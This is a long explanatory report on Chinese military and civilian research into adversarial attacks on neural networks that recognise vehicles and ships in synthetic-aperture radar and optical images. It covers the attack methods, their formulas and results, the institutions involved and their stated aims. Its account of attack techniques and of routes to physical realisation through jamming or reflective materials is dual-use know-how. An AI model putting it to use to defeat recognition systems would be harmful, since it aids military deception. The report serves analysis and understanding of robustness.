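# Chinese research on adversarial attacks against radar and optical target recognition

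## Radar images, target recognition and adversarial examples

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) is radar on a moving aircraft or satellite that combines many echoes into a detailed image of the ground. It supplies its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar* (Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues, 2013) lists uses ranging from climate research to security. Engineers have tried for decades to automate the naming of objects in these images with automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which assigns an object to a class, such as tank or truck.

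The most accurate ATR software uses neural networks, which have a well-documented weakness. Someone who knows how a network works can make it misclassify an object by changing the image too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers at Chinese universities and institutes, many of them military or aerospace, have published extensively on this weakness, both in radar images and in optical images from satellites and aircraft. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review from the People's Liberation Army's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), gives an example in which a faint pattern added to the radar image of a self-propelled howitzer makes a network label it a bulldozer with high confidence.

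### From echoes to an image

A SAR flies along a track with its antenna pointed to the side, sending out microwave pulses and recording the echoes after each one. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Echoes from two objects at nearly the same distance overlap. Natural Resources Canada's *Viewing Geometry and Spatial Resolution* explains that the echoes separate only when the objects' distances from the radar differ by more than half the length of the pulse. Modern radars avoid needing extremely short pulses by sweeping the frequency during a longer one and compressing the echo afterwards by computer. The finest resolution in distance is then c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency sweep.

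Fine resolution along the flight track is harder to get, because the beam of any antenna small enough to fly spreads widely over a long distance. SAR overcomes this by using the platform's motion. While an object is in the beam, its distance r from the radar shrinks, reaches a minimum and grows again. The phase of each echo (its position within the cycle of the wave) follows that distance as −4πr/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Each point on the ground therefore leaves a curve of phases in the recording, close to a parabola and centred on the moment the radar passed by. The raw data are unrecognizable as an image until the processor adds up the echoes that fit each curve and puts the sum into one pixel. The result is as sharp as if the antenna had been as long as the stretch of flight during which the point was in the beam, hence the name "synthetic aperture".

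Most of the research uses one dataset. For the radar that collected it, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022), another NUDT paper, gives a frequency of 9.6 GHz, a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz, and an angle of 0.051 radians, about three degrees, over which echoes were combined. The resolution is 25 centimetres in distance, from the formula c/2B, and 31 centimetres along the track. Processing blurs the image somewhat, which makes the final resolution one foot in each direction. A vehicle seven metres long therefore covers little more than twenty resolution cells.

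### What a vehicle looks like to a radar

Flat metal reflects microwaves much like a mirror, sending most of the pulse away from the radar unless the surface faces the radar. The strong echoes come from right-angled corners between plates, edges and some curved surfaces, which engineers call scattering centres. Peng and colleagues note that at high frequencies the sum of these separate echoes is close to the echo of the whole vehicle. A standard formula describes each scattering centre by its position, strength and a few other attributes. In the image the vehicle appears as a small group of bright spots, which change when it turns because other corners then face the radar.

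Radar images have extreme contrast. *Deep Learning Meets SAR* (Zhu, Montazeri and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of up to 90 decibels, a factor of a billion in power, for sharp images from the German satellite TerraSAR-X. Most pixels are at the dim end of that range, with a long tail of very bright ones. A vehicle casts a shadow on its far side, where the beam does not reach. Tall parts appear to lean towards the radar, an effect called layover, because the top of an object can be nearer to the sensor than its base. *Deep Learning and Earth Observation to Support the Sustainable Development Goals* (2021) notes that a moving vehicle also appears in the wrong place.

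The ground around the vehicle looks grainy in a radar image, an effect called speckle. Each resolution cell of a field contains many small reflectors, such as stones and stalks, and *A review of deep-learning techniques for SAR image restoration* (2021) attributes speckle to interference between their echoes. The echoes reinforce each other in some cells and mostly cancel in others, so even a uniform field looks mottled. In lecture slides from the European Space Agency (ESA, 2021), the standard deviation of the speckle equals the average brightness. Averaging several independent "looks" at the same ground reduces speckle by the square root of their number but blurs the image. Speckle multiplies the signal, whereas ordinary camera noise adds to it, so speckle is stronger on brighter ground.

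All this makes radar images hard for people to interpret. The ESA slides list this difficulty among the effects of speckle. *Deep Learning as Applied in SAR Target Recognition and Terrain Classification* (2017), by Xu, Wang and Jin of Fudan University in Shanghai, describes how SAR differs from ordinary vision: it uses microwaves instead of light and interference instead of focusing, it views the scene from above, and one axis of the image is distance, where an eye or a camera would have an angle. This argument rests on physics, and tests of trained analysts would be better evidence. Still, it explains the appeal of software. It also suggests why errors in that software could be serious, since few people could tell from a few dozen bright pixels that a howitzer had been labelled a bulldozer, a mistake anyone would see in a photograph.

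### Training a network: A-ConvNet and MSTAR

Older ATR software compared an image with a library of templates, using features that engineers had designed by hand. A neural network instead derives its features from examples. It applies a long series of simple arithmetic steps, with adjustable numbers called weights, to the brightness values of the image. This produces a score for each class, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. In a convolutional network, the most common type in this field, the early steps slide small filters across the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs.

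Training means finding good weights. For each labelled image the computer calculates a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the true class a high probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 99 percent gives a loss of 0.01, and 5 percent gives a loss of 3. The computer then works out the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the training images, the engineers freeze the weights and test the network on images not used in training.

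Labelled radar images are scarce, and a large network can memorise a small set. The Fudan group designed A-ConvNet (also written A-ConvNets) in 2016 to avoid this. It has five convolutional layers and omits the "fully connected" layers, which hold most of the weights in many other networks. Peng and colleagues count 303,498 adjustable numbers in it, against 128.8 million in VGG11, a network for ordinary photographs. A-ConvNet takes images of 88 by 88 pixels. The stored images measure 128 by 128, so engineers can create more training images by cropping each one at 1,681 slightly different positions. The Fudan group used 27,000 training images, according to *Enlightening Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge of Confounding Factors* (2016). Photographs can also be rotated to create more training data, but Zhu and colleagues warn against doing this with SAR images, because the shadow would fall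 where no radar could cast it.

Those images come from MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, a US programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded in the 1990s. An airborne radar from Sandia National Laboratories took the pictures in X-band, at a wavelength of about three centimetres, with one-foot resolution. It covered each vehicle from all sides, roughly one image per degree. The usual test separates the images by depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down: 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing. Peng and colleagues give these counts:

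| Vehicle | Kind | Training images (17°) | Test images (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | infantry fighting vehicle | 233 | 195 |
| BRDM2 | armoured scout car | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | armoured personnel carrier | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | tank | 299 | 273 |
| T72 | tank | 232 | 196 |
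| ZIL131 | truck | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU234 | anti-aircraft gun | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 2,747 | 2,425 |

Other papers use different totals. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) uses 3,671 training and 3,203 test images for the same pair of angles, probably because its selection includes several individual vehicles of some types. The table above lists only one serial number for each type, so the network trains and tests on the same ten physical vehicles, seen from viewpoints two degrees apart.

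Xu and colleagues report 99.13 percent accuracy for A-ConvNet, or about twenty errors in the test set. The network did worst on the BTR60, misclassifying seven of its 195 images, four of them as the anti-aircraft gun. Peng and colleagues rebuilt the network and got 98.1 percent. These figures don't show how much the networks rely on the vehicles themselves, since Shaya's network still reached 73.3 percent on MSTAR with the vehicle blanked out and only a strip of ground visible.

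### Adversarial examples and their size limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. The change is called a perturbation. Gao and colleagues describe the calculation as the reverse of training. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the image stays fixed, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

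There has to be a limit on the change, or the problem becomes trivial: one could replace the picture of the tank with a picture of a truck. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S

Here x is the image, y its true class, θ the weights, L the loss, δ the perturbation and S the set of perturbations that the limit allows. Peng and colleagues state the goal more directly, requiring the model's answer for x + δ to differ from y while the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε. The two versions differ slightly because the loss can rise a good deal before the top-scoring class changes. Experimenters generally use the loss to search for a perturbation, then count the attack as successful only if the class changes.

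Three ways of measuring the size of δ are common:

- L0 is the number of pixels that change at all. A tight L0 limit produces a few isolated spots, each of which may be glaring.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and so a measure of the perturbation's total energy. It allows a trade between many faint changes and a few strong ones.
- L∞ is the largest change in any one pixel. Every pixel may move, but none by more than ε.

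Results under different kinds of limit, such as L∞ and L2, are hard to compare because the limits allow very different changes to an image. In an 88 by 88 image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing all 7,744 pixels by 4/255 (four steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale) gives an L∞ size of 0.016 and an L2 size of 1.38. Under the same L2 limit, an attacker could instead change one pixel from black to white and almost do the same to a second.

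The limits come from research on photographs, where they approximate changes a person would not notice, and they suit radar images less well. A change of four brightness steps is negligible on a bright scattering centre but amounts to 40 percent on dim ground with a brightness of ten, although speckle would help to hide it from a viewer. The limits also do not directly reflect what someone beside a real vehicle could do, since that person can alter the radar echoes but has no access to the pixels.

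### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

The simplest way to find a perturbation dates from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the same calculation as training, but takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The method keeps only that sign and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

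x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

One pass through the network and back is enough.

Why should such tiny steps matter? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest model there is, a linear score that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose a positive score means "tank" and a negative one "truck". To push the score down, an attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. With a change of ε per pixel, n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. For A-ConvNet's image format, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, that is

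4/255 × 0.01 × 7,744 ≈ 1.2

No single pixel changes visibly, and each contributes less than 0.0002 to the shift, but all 7,744 contributions shift the score in the same direction. If the model turns scores into probabilities in the standard way, an image it rated 75 percent likely to be a tank drops to 47 percent, and the label flips. An image rated at 99 percent drops only to 97, so this perturbation would not change its label.

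Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 4/255 at random, and every weight has magnitude 0.01, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.014, which is 88 times (the square root of 7,744) smaller than the shift from an attack. A network can therefore cope well with natural noise and still fail against a perturbation no larger than that noise. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same gap with handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4 percent of their FGSM examples. Adding random noise to the training images left the error at 86.2 percent or above, whereas training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9 percent. Training on attacked images, called adversarial training, is still the standard defence.

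The linear model provides useful intuition but does not fully explain deep networks. Its central assumption is that a network behaves linearly near an image, so that the clean image and its FGSM version lie in one linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the two in different regions, with more bends in the FGSM direction than in random ones. FGSM still works in practice, but the finding suggests that one long straight step may miss the best perturbation.

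Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It usually starts from a random point within the limit, computes the gradient, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then repeats from the new point. If a pixel moves further than ε from its original value, the method returns it to the edge of the allowed range, a step called "projection". Peng and colleagues, for instance, use 20 steps, each a tenth of the limit. To test how good PGD's results are, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments used only small photographs and digits, but the conjecture made PGD the standard benchmark for attacks and defences.

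### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. Attacks that rely on such knowledge are called white-box attacks, while in black-box attacks the attacker doesn't know the network's internals. Gao and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. Under their definition of black-box, the attacker can still submit images and observe the outputs. They concede that this is generous for radar, because an opponent in the field would neither share a model nor return its outputs.

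An attacker without access to the target model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate, and compute the perturbation on that. If the perturbation also fools the target model, it is said to transfer. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a model on many different images, so the attacker does not need to know in advance which image the sensor will record.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so it only has to raise the loss for the true class. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer, such as "truck" for a tank, and does so by lowering the loss for that class until it becomes the most probable. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), another NUDT review, sorts 32 published methods by the attacker's knowledge, the aim, the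 type of limit on the perturbation's size, and whether the perturbation is universal. Backdoor attacks differ from all of these because the attacker interferes during training, tampering with the data or the model to plant a hidden response to a trigger pattern. The network behaves normally until that pattern appears.

Two figures summarize most experiments. The fooling rate, which some papers call the attack success rate, is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly, so on the same images the two add up to 100 percent. Both figures depend on the choice of images, since a model makes some errors without any attack. Peng and colleagues use 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, that all eight of their networks classified correctly beforehand, so that every error results from the attack.

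Their results also show that a fooling rate means little without the limit on perturbation size and the network tested. With PGD at 4/255, A-ConvNet's robust accuracy was 41.9 percent, a fooling rate of 58.1 percent. The fooling rate fell to 5.3 percent at 1.40/255 and 2.3 percent at 0.82/255. But MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for photographs, failed on all 1,000 images at 0.78/255, even though the two networks' accuracy on clean images differed by less than one percentage point.

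### Three levels of realism

The attacks described so far alter a stored image. Peng and colleagues call an attack digital if it feeds the altered image straight into the network, and physical if it has to remain effective after the victim's own sensor has formed the image. An attack on a working radar would have to be physical, and for radar the two kinds differ greatly. A printed pattern looks much the same when photographed, as Gao and colleagues observe, but a pattern in a SAR image has to arise from echoes that add up correctly over the whole flight path. The experiments in this field fall into three levels according to how much of the imaging process they include.

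The lowest level consists of image-domain experiments, in which researchers edit the pixels of existing images. These experiments require few resources, are exact, and measure the network's sensitivity well, but they do not show whether any object or signal could produce the edited image.

In simulated physical experiments, researchers model the radar and the objects it observes, add reflectors, coatings or jamming signals, compute the resulting image and pass it to the network. This rules out perturbations that no echo could create, but only to the extent that the simulation accurately represents the terrain, the vehicle, the flight path and the noise.

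In a field experiment, a real sensor images real objects. It is the only kind of test that includes placement errors, changes in viewing angle and the sensor's own processing all without anyone having to model them. In 2023, Gao and colleagues judged that adversarial examples for radar had no reliable physical implementation and were still far from practical use.

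## Who does this research and what it says it is for

Both military and civilian universities in China do this research. Their papers name the authors' employers and funders, and the *Journal of Radars*, a Chinese journal that has published much of the work, also briefly describes each author's field. The authors usually give a reason for studying the attacks.

### Military universities

Most of the researchers who worked on two of the field's three main reviews are at NUDT, in Changsha. The scattering-model study by Peng and colleagues has five authors, all at NUDT, with four in the College of Electronic Science and one in the College of System Engineering. The 2021 review by Sun and colleagues also has five authors. Four work in the College of Electronic Science and specialise in interpreting satellite and aerial images. The fifth, Chen Jin, is at the Beijing Institute of Remote Sensing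 Information and works on automating that interpretation.

Other NUDT authors come from radar engineering and electronic warfare, the contest over who can use radio and radar. Gong Zhenghui, who co-wrote the 2023 review by Gao and colleagues, works on radar countermeasures and on resistance to jamming, the blocking or deceiving of a radar with false signals. The *Journal of Radars* received *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR*, a newer NUDT paper by Su, Quan and colleagues, in September 2025. Su's field is new types of radar and "intelligent electronic countermeasures". Three of the paper's co-authors also work on jammer design, and published a 2025 paper on how to arrange a jamming system with several sources.

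The PLA Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou is another military centre. *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists all five researchers at the university's Institute of Data and Target Engineering. Two of them were master's students. The work needed only the public MSTAR images and a Windows computer with a laptop graphics card.

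### Civilian universities and Unit 93221

Fudan University in Shanghai, where A-ConvNet originated, now publishes attacks as well. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attack networks that locate objects in a larger radar scene. They work in a laboratory for electromagnetic-wave science under the Ministry of Education. With a fourth Fudan colleague, they also wrote *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it.

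Li Haifeng of Central South University lists among his research fields both attacks on AI that interprets radar, optical and infrared images and ways to counter them. He is a corresponding author of the third review, *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024). Beijing Institute of Technology lists among its publications *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition* (Zheng, Han and colleagues), a study of targeted attacks that transfer between models. Ruan and colleagues also cite a 2016 doctoral thesis from Northwestern Polytechnical University on artificial materials that hide objects from radar.

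*An Active Jammer-based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest link between a civilian university and the armed forces. Four of the five authors work at Beijing University of Chemical Technology. The fifth, Xue Qinghua, belongs to PLA Unit 93221 in Beijing and works on "target cognition countermeasures". The team simulated a transmitter whose signals mix with a vehicle's radar echoes and make networks misclassify the vehicle.

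Xue's affiliation with a numbered unit is more significant than an address at NUDT or in Zhengzhou. Staff at military universities publish routinely because their institutions exist to teach and do research. A numbered unit has less reason to publish, so Xue's name on the paper suggests that someone in the forces outside the academies is interested in the method. It doesn't show that the unit commissioned the study or owns such a jammer, and the unit's role can't be identified from its number.

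Civilian and military researchers also edit one another's papers. Ji Kefeng of NUDT, who co-wrote the 2021 review, was the editor responsible for the jammer paper. Xu Feng, first author of the 2017 Fudan paper on radar recognition, was the editor responsible for the 2021 and 2023 reviews.

### Grants and open publication

The three reviews, the jammer paper and the studies by Wan and Su all name one funder, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main civilian source of grants for basic research. None names a military sponsor.

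Affiliations and grants show that PLA institutions employ people who understand these attacks and train students in them, and that a civilian foundation considers the subject worth funding. They do not show whether the armed forces have used any of this research. The civilian grants do not rule out a military purpose, because the foundation also funds PLA universities, and a grant acknowledgement may omit salaries, laboratories or a sponsor who prefers not to be named. A PLA affiliation is also weak evidence of a military purpose, since a master's student in Zhengzhou needs publications much as a student in Shanghai does, and a short paper based on public images need not belong to any weapons project.

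Publishing such work openly is not unusual. The Fudan group has put the code for its object-detection attack online, and the Zhengzhou group has posted its data, so an opponent can study both. Researchers outside China also publish on the subject. The 2024 review cites a paper by Ye, Kannan, Prasanna and colleagues on attacking a radar classifier, from a 2023 conference in Orlando on machine learning for "multi-domain operations", a US military term.

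Open publications do not show whether classified programmes exist or, if they do, whether they are far ahead of the published work. Tests with current military radars and vehicles are the kind of work any country would be most likely to keep secret, so their absence from the open literature is only weak evidence that nobody has done them.

### Three reviews, 2021 to 2024

The *Journal of Radars* published reviews of the field in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and their emphasis moved from making networks robust towards attacking them physically.

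Sun and colleagues wrote the 2021 review largely from the defender's side. They warn that small perturbations endanger neural networks in medicine, security, driverless cars and the armed forces. They cover tampering with training data as well as attacks on trained networks. Besides the 32 attacks, they list 60 defences, mostly from research on ordinary photographs, and about two dozen measures of network robustness. They say they aim to help make recognition networks more robust in open, changing and hostile environments.

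By 2023 there were enough radar studies for Gao and colleagues to concentrate on those. They tabulate 14 studies of attacks on two-dimensional radar images and sort them by how much radar physics each takes into account:

- Three apply methods from photographs without adapting them.
- Four take the properties of radar images into account but not how anyone could produce the perturbation physically.
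- Four confine the perturbation to part of the image, without connecting the changed pixels to a radar signal.
- Three consider physical production, though only for a stationary target in a single image.

The review also covers attacks on range profiles, which are one-dimensional radar signatures, and gives defence a table of its own with nine studies.

The Chinese titles of the 2021 paper and the 2023 review both use the word *duikang*, which the English titles translate as "adversarial" in 2021 and "countermeasures" in 2023. *Duikang* is the normal term for "adversarial" in machine learning and also part of the normal term for electronic countermeasures, so the change in translation is weak evidence of a turn towards warfare. The contents are better evidence, and the 2023 review still includes a substantial part on defence.

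The change is much clearer in a 2024 paper by Ruan and colleagues, which traces the methods, in the words of its subtitle, "from digital domain to physical domain". They consider most existing work inadequate. They call even the attacks based on scattering centres "pseudo-physical", because these still end with editing a finished image. They divide radar imaging into six stages, from the outgoing pulse to the final picture, and say that earlier attacks intervene only at the last. They want to act earlier, either by changing the target's reflecting properties or by altering the returning echo with interference of finely controlled strength and phase. All six of their tables deal with attacks. The second and third works in their bibliography are a textbook on electronic warfare and a paper on deceiving radar satellites, whereas the first in Sun and colleagues' is a paper on evaluating and defending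 AI applications.

The three reviews have different authors, so the differences between them don't show one group changing its mind. The 2024 review, which focuses most on attack, has a professor at a civilian university as a corresponding author, while the robustness review came mainly from a PLA university. Part of the shift is also ordinary scientific progress. Once experiments had repeatedly shown that edited pixels fool a network, the obvious next question was whether a real object or signal could do the same, and a defender needs the answer as much as an attacker does. Newer work continues in this direction; for example, *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* limits the strength of added bright spots to what a radar can record and checks the result with simulated echoes.

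### Reasons the authors give

Many authors present their attacks as tests that will help build better networks. Peng and colleagues want to "better highlight and further prevent the adversarial risks" of using neural networks for military and homeland-security tasks. They pursue this aim by training a network on their own attack and measuring how much the network improves.

Other papers state the robustness aim in one sentence, but their experiments serve a different aim. Wan and colleagues write that research on attacks has "contributed to developing a more robust SAR-ATR model". But they criticise earlier methods as too slow for attacks with "high real-time requirements", and they point out that an attacker could place absorbing or strongly reflecting material around a target. They test no defence and plan to study black-box attacks next. Faster attacks are also useful for defence, since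 adversarial training requires a great many attacked images, but they don't give that as their reason. In another 2024 paper from the Zhengzhou group, *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, Wan, Liu, Niu and colleagues start from the complaint that the field "lacks effective black-box attack algorithms".

Su and colleagues also combine defensive and offensive aims. They open by calling the study of adversarial examples essential to making radar recognition robust. They then search for the best compromise between misleading a network and escaping notice, and count it as a strength that the resulting images still mislead networks under six defence strategies. Defenders could learn from that result too, but they designed the search to improve the attack.

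Zhou and colleagues say more directly that they want to give chosen targets "remote sensing stealth" so that adversaries cannot detect or recognise them. The English abstract uses "adversaries", which machine-learning researchers use for any attacker, but the Chinese abstract uses a word that means the enemy side. The researchers also hope to guide the use of jamming signals in real-world scenarios. The Fudan group comes close to this when it says its object-detection attack has "strong potential for physical realization" because the attack resembles electronic jamming.

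An attack on a recognition network protects the targets it is meant to recognise, so the words "attack" and "defence" can mislead. Zhou and colleagues describe their method in Chinese as a new approach to the security protection of specific targets, much as an army would describe camouflage. The same finding can also help the network's owner. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents adversarial examples as a threat to tasks that rely on radar recognition, including wartime reconnaissance and environmental monitoring.

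Statements of purpose are therefore weak evidence by themselves. A sentence about robustness is easy to add, and an author may mention the enemy only to make a simulation sound useful. The experiments are better evidence, and they support the stated concern with robustness much more strongly in the work of Peng and colleagues than in that of Wan or Su.

### PLA authors in a 2021 competition

PLA researchers have also worked on adversarial attacks outside radar. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from a US research organisation, describes a competition at that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the main international meetings on image analysis. The paper summarising the results had 38 authors, seven of them with PLA affiliations. CNA gives their institution as the "PLA Engineering University".

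The contest concerned "unrestricted" attacks, which have no cap on how far each pixel may change. Entrants could rotate or crop an image or add a shadow, as long as a person would still recognise what the image showed. The best entry fooled the classifiers on 90.69 percent of images, which isn't comparable with fooling rates under a tight limit on pixel changes.

CNA says the PLA could use the experience to get better at defeating an opponent's image classifiers or to make its own classifiers harder to fool. CNA reports no evidence that the PLA has done either.

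## Experiments that alter image pixels with full knowledge of the model

In white-box experiments in the image domain, the attacker knows every weight of the network and can change every pixel of its input. An attacker who knows less about the network could not do better by editing the same images within the same limits, so these experiments mark the upper bound of what such editing can achieve. However, each fooling rate comes from one particular search method, and if that method misses a perturbation that would fool the network, the network is more fragile than the rate suggests.

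### First tests on ships and vehicles

In 2020, Xu Yanjie, Sun Hao, Lei Lin and colleagues applied attack methods developed for photographs to radar images of ships in *The Research for the Robustness of SAR Ship Identification CNN*. They found that small changes easily fooled most of the networks they tried. Sun and Lei also co-wrote the 2021 NUDT review, which gives detailed results for one network, ResNet101. The images came from FUSAR-Ship, a dataset built from images taken by the Chinese radar satellite Gaofen-3. The team selected 420 good images: 158 of cargo ships, 122 of container ships, 94 of fishing boats and 46 of tankers. They used four fifths for training and the rest for testing.

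Two of the white-box attacks, FGSM and PGD, could change each pixel by at most 16/255. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner (C&W), had no fixed limit and searched for the smallest change that would alter the label. DeepFool treats the nearby decision boundary between classes as flat, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. C&W runs a long search that balances the size of the change against its effect on the model's scores.

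| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Structural similarity to the original (1 = identical) | Margin of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.79% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| PGD | 29.07% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| DeepFool | 29.07% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| C&W | 40.70% | 0.96 | 0.12 |

PGD and DeepFool did equal damage, but DeepFool's images looked far more like the originals. They also had a smaller margin, which is the gap in probability between the wrong class and the next most likely class, and a rough measure of how much noise the error would withstand. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the decision boundary, so a little extra noise may push it back. This matters when a perturbation has to pass through a real, noisy sensor.

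The test set had only about 85 images, so each one changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. The 41 percent that survived the C&W attack also does not show that the network is robust. When the size of the change to an image is unlimited, some change that causes a misclassification always exists, and the search probably stopped too early to find it.

Li Haifeng and colleagues followed in 2021 with a study of vehicles. According to a review by Gao and colleagues, Li's team attacked five standard networks under an L∞ limit, using MSTAR and a second radar dataset, and found that images rich in features were the easiest to disturb. Gao and colleagues also conclude from this early group of papers that networks with more complex structures were easier to fool, and that the wrong answers fell mostly into a few classes.

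The first finding fits the later NUDT measurements, in which the small A-ConvNet resisted attacks much better than MobileNetV2. The second plausibly arises because an untargeted attack pushes the image over the nearest boundary, which usually belongs to a similar class. *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of optical images by Li's group, traced the errors to classes that lie close together in the network's internal features.

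Many fooling rates are less militarily meaningful because untargeted tests count any wrong label as a full success. Labelling a T72 as a T62 counts as much as labelling it as a truck, which is a much more serious error. The T72 and T62 are both tanks, and a commander might react to either in the same way.

### Generators in place of searches

C&W may need hundreds of passes through the network for every image. In *Fast C&W* (2022), Du, Huo and colleagues argued that the features a deep network extracts from radar images are highly redundant, and trained a second network, a U-Net, to produce the perturbation directly. A U-Net compresses an image and then expands it to full size. Training it is slow, but afterwards it needs only one pass per image. Gao and colleagues report that the attack ran much faster than ordinary C&W and worked about as well.

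At the PLA Information Engineering University, Wan and colleagues combined this idea with a limit on the number of changed pixels. Their generator has one branch that decides how strongly to change each pixel and another that decides where. The second branch gives every position a score, and a threshold turns the scores into ones (change this pixel) and zeros (leave it alone). The generator's training loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

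L = λ₁ · L_attack + λ₂ · ‖x̃ − x‖₂ + λ₃ · ‖R‖₁

The first part falls as the victim network grows more confident in any wrong class. The second is the L2 distance between the altered image x̃ and the original x. The third counts the changed pixels by adding up the ones in the location map R. When the team removed it, the generator altered every pixel in the image.

Before the attack, the five tested networks recognised between 96.17 and 98.72 percent of the MSTAR test images. The attack cut recognition below 13 percent on all five, and to 4.58 percent on GoogLeNet, where the best of four older sparse attacks had left 12.24 percent. It changed fewer than eight of the 16,384 pixels, while the older attacks needed to change at least three times as many. It took under 0.0025 seconds per image, compared with 0.0971 seconds for the fastest competing attack.

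The gain in concealment was negligible. On InceptionV3, structural similarity to the original image rose from 0.9892 to 0.9896. This measure also overstates how well sparse attacks are hidden, because it averages over the whole image, and a few altered pixels barely change the average even if they are obvious to a viewer.

Wan and colleagues suggest using absorbing or reflecting material to make these changes, which is optimistic even for so few pixels. A real reflector shows up as a small blurred spot covering several pixels. The generator also picks new positions for each image, but a vehicle's crew would have to fix the material in place before knowing the radar's viewing angle. The generator's speed would help someone who alters signals or files as they arrive, but it is little use to the crew, since mounting a reflector takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

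The number of pixels an attack must change depends heavily on the images. In the ship experiment, a one-pixel attack left accuracy at 79.82 percent. Sun and colleagues had more success changing one pixel at the same position in matching optical and radar land-cover images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The optical classifier's accuracy fell from 92.36 to 30.98 percent and the radar classifier's from 81.24 to 42.07 percent. Their attack needs only the networks' outputs, not full knowledge of the models.

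### Keeping the changes on the target

Gao and colleagues give one reason for confining changes to the target: a vehicle moves and its surroundings change, so a perturbation painted on the ground behind it would not last. Several groups confined the changes with a mask, a map that marks which pixels belong to the vehicle. Meng, Zhang and Ma made theirs with filters that respond to texture. Others used a brightness threshold chosen to separate target from background as cleanly as possible. The attack then runs as usual, but the program discards any change outside the mask. Wu and Xu of NUDT confined the changes further, to one small cluster, and report that minor local perturbations are still effective.

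A mask keeps an attack from altering pixels in unrealistic places, but the pixels inside it can still take values that no radar would record. The 2026 paper *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* keeps the mask and the small number of altered points, and adds a cap on brightness. Its average success rate over ten networks was 35.81 percent, whereas Wan's unmasked generator fooled its networks on more than 87 percent of images. The constraints probably explain a good part of the gap, though the two attacks also search in different ways, which may explain some of it.

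### Warping the image: the SRAW attack

Networks trained on MSTAR rely surprisingly heavily on the ground. The network mentioned earlier still recognised most vehicles after they had been blanked out. Gao and colleagues describe similar evidence from SAR-BagNet, a network that lets researchers see how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. The background contributed a large share before adversarial training, but afterwards the network relied mainly on the vehicle.

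The likely cause is the data. When images of one vehicle type share the same kind of ground, a network can use the ground to identify the type. Training does not separate this accidental correlation from features of the vehicle itself, and the correlation still helps on the test images because it is present there too.

The Fudan attack SRAW (Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping) is designed to exploit this. Zhang and colleagues show heatmaps in which a network's attention falls more on the background than on the vehicle. They conclude that an attacker should distort the background heavily and the vehicle hardly at all. SRAW does so by bending the picture:

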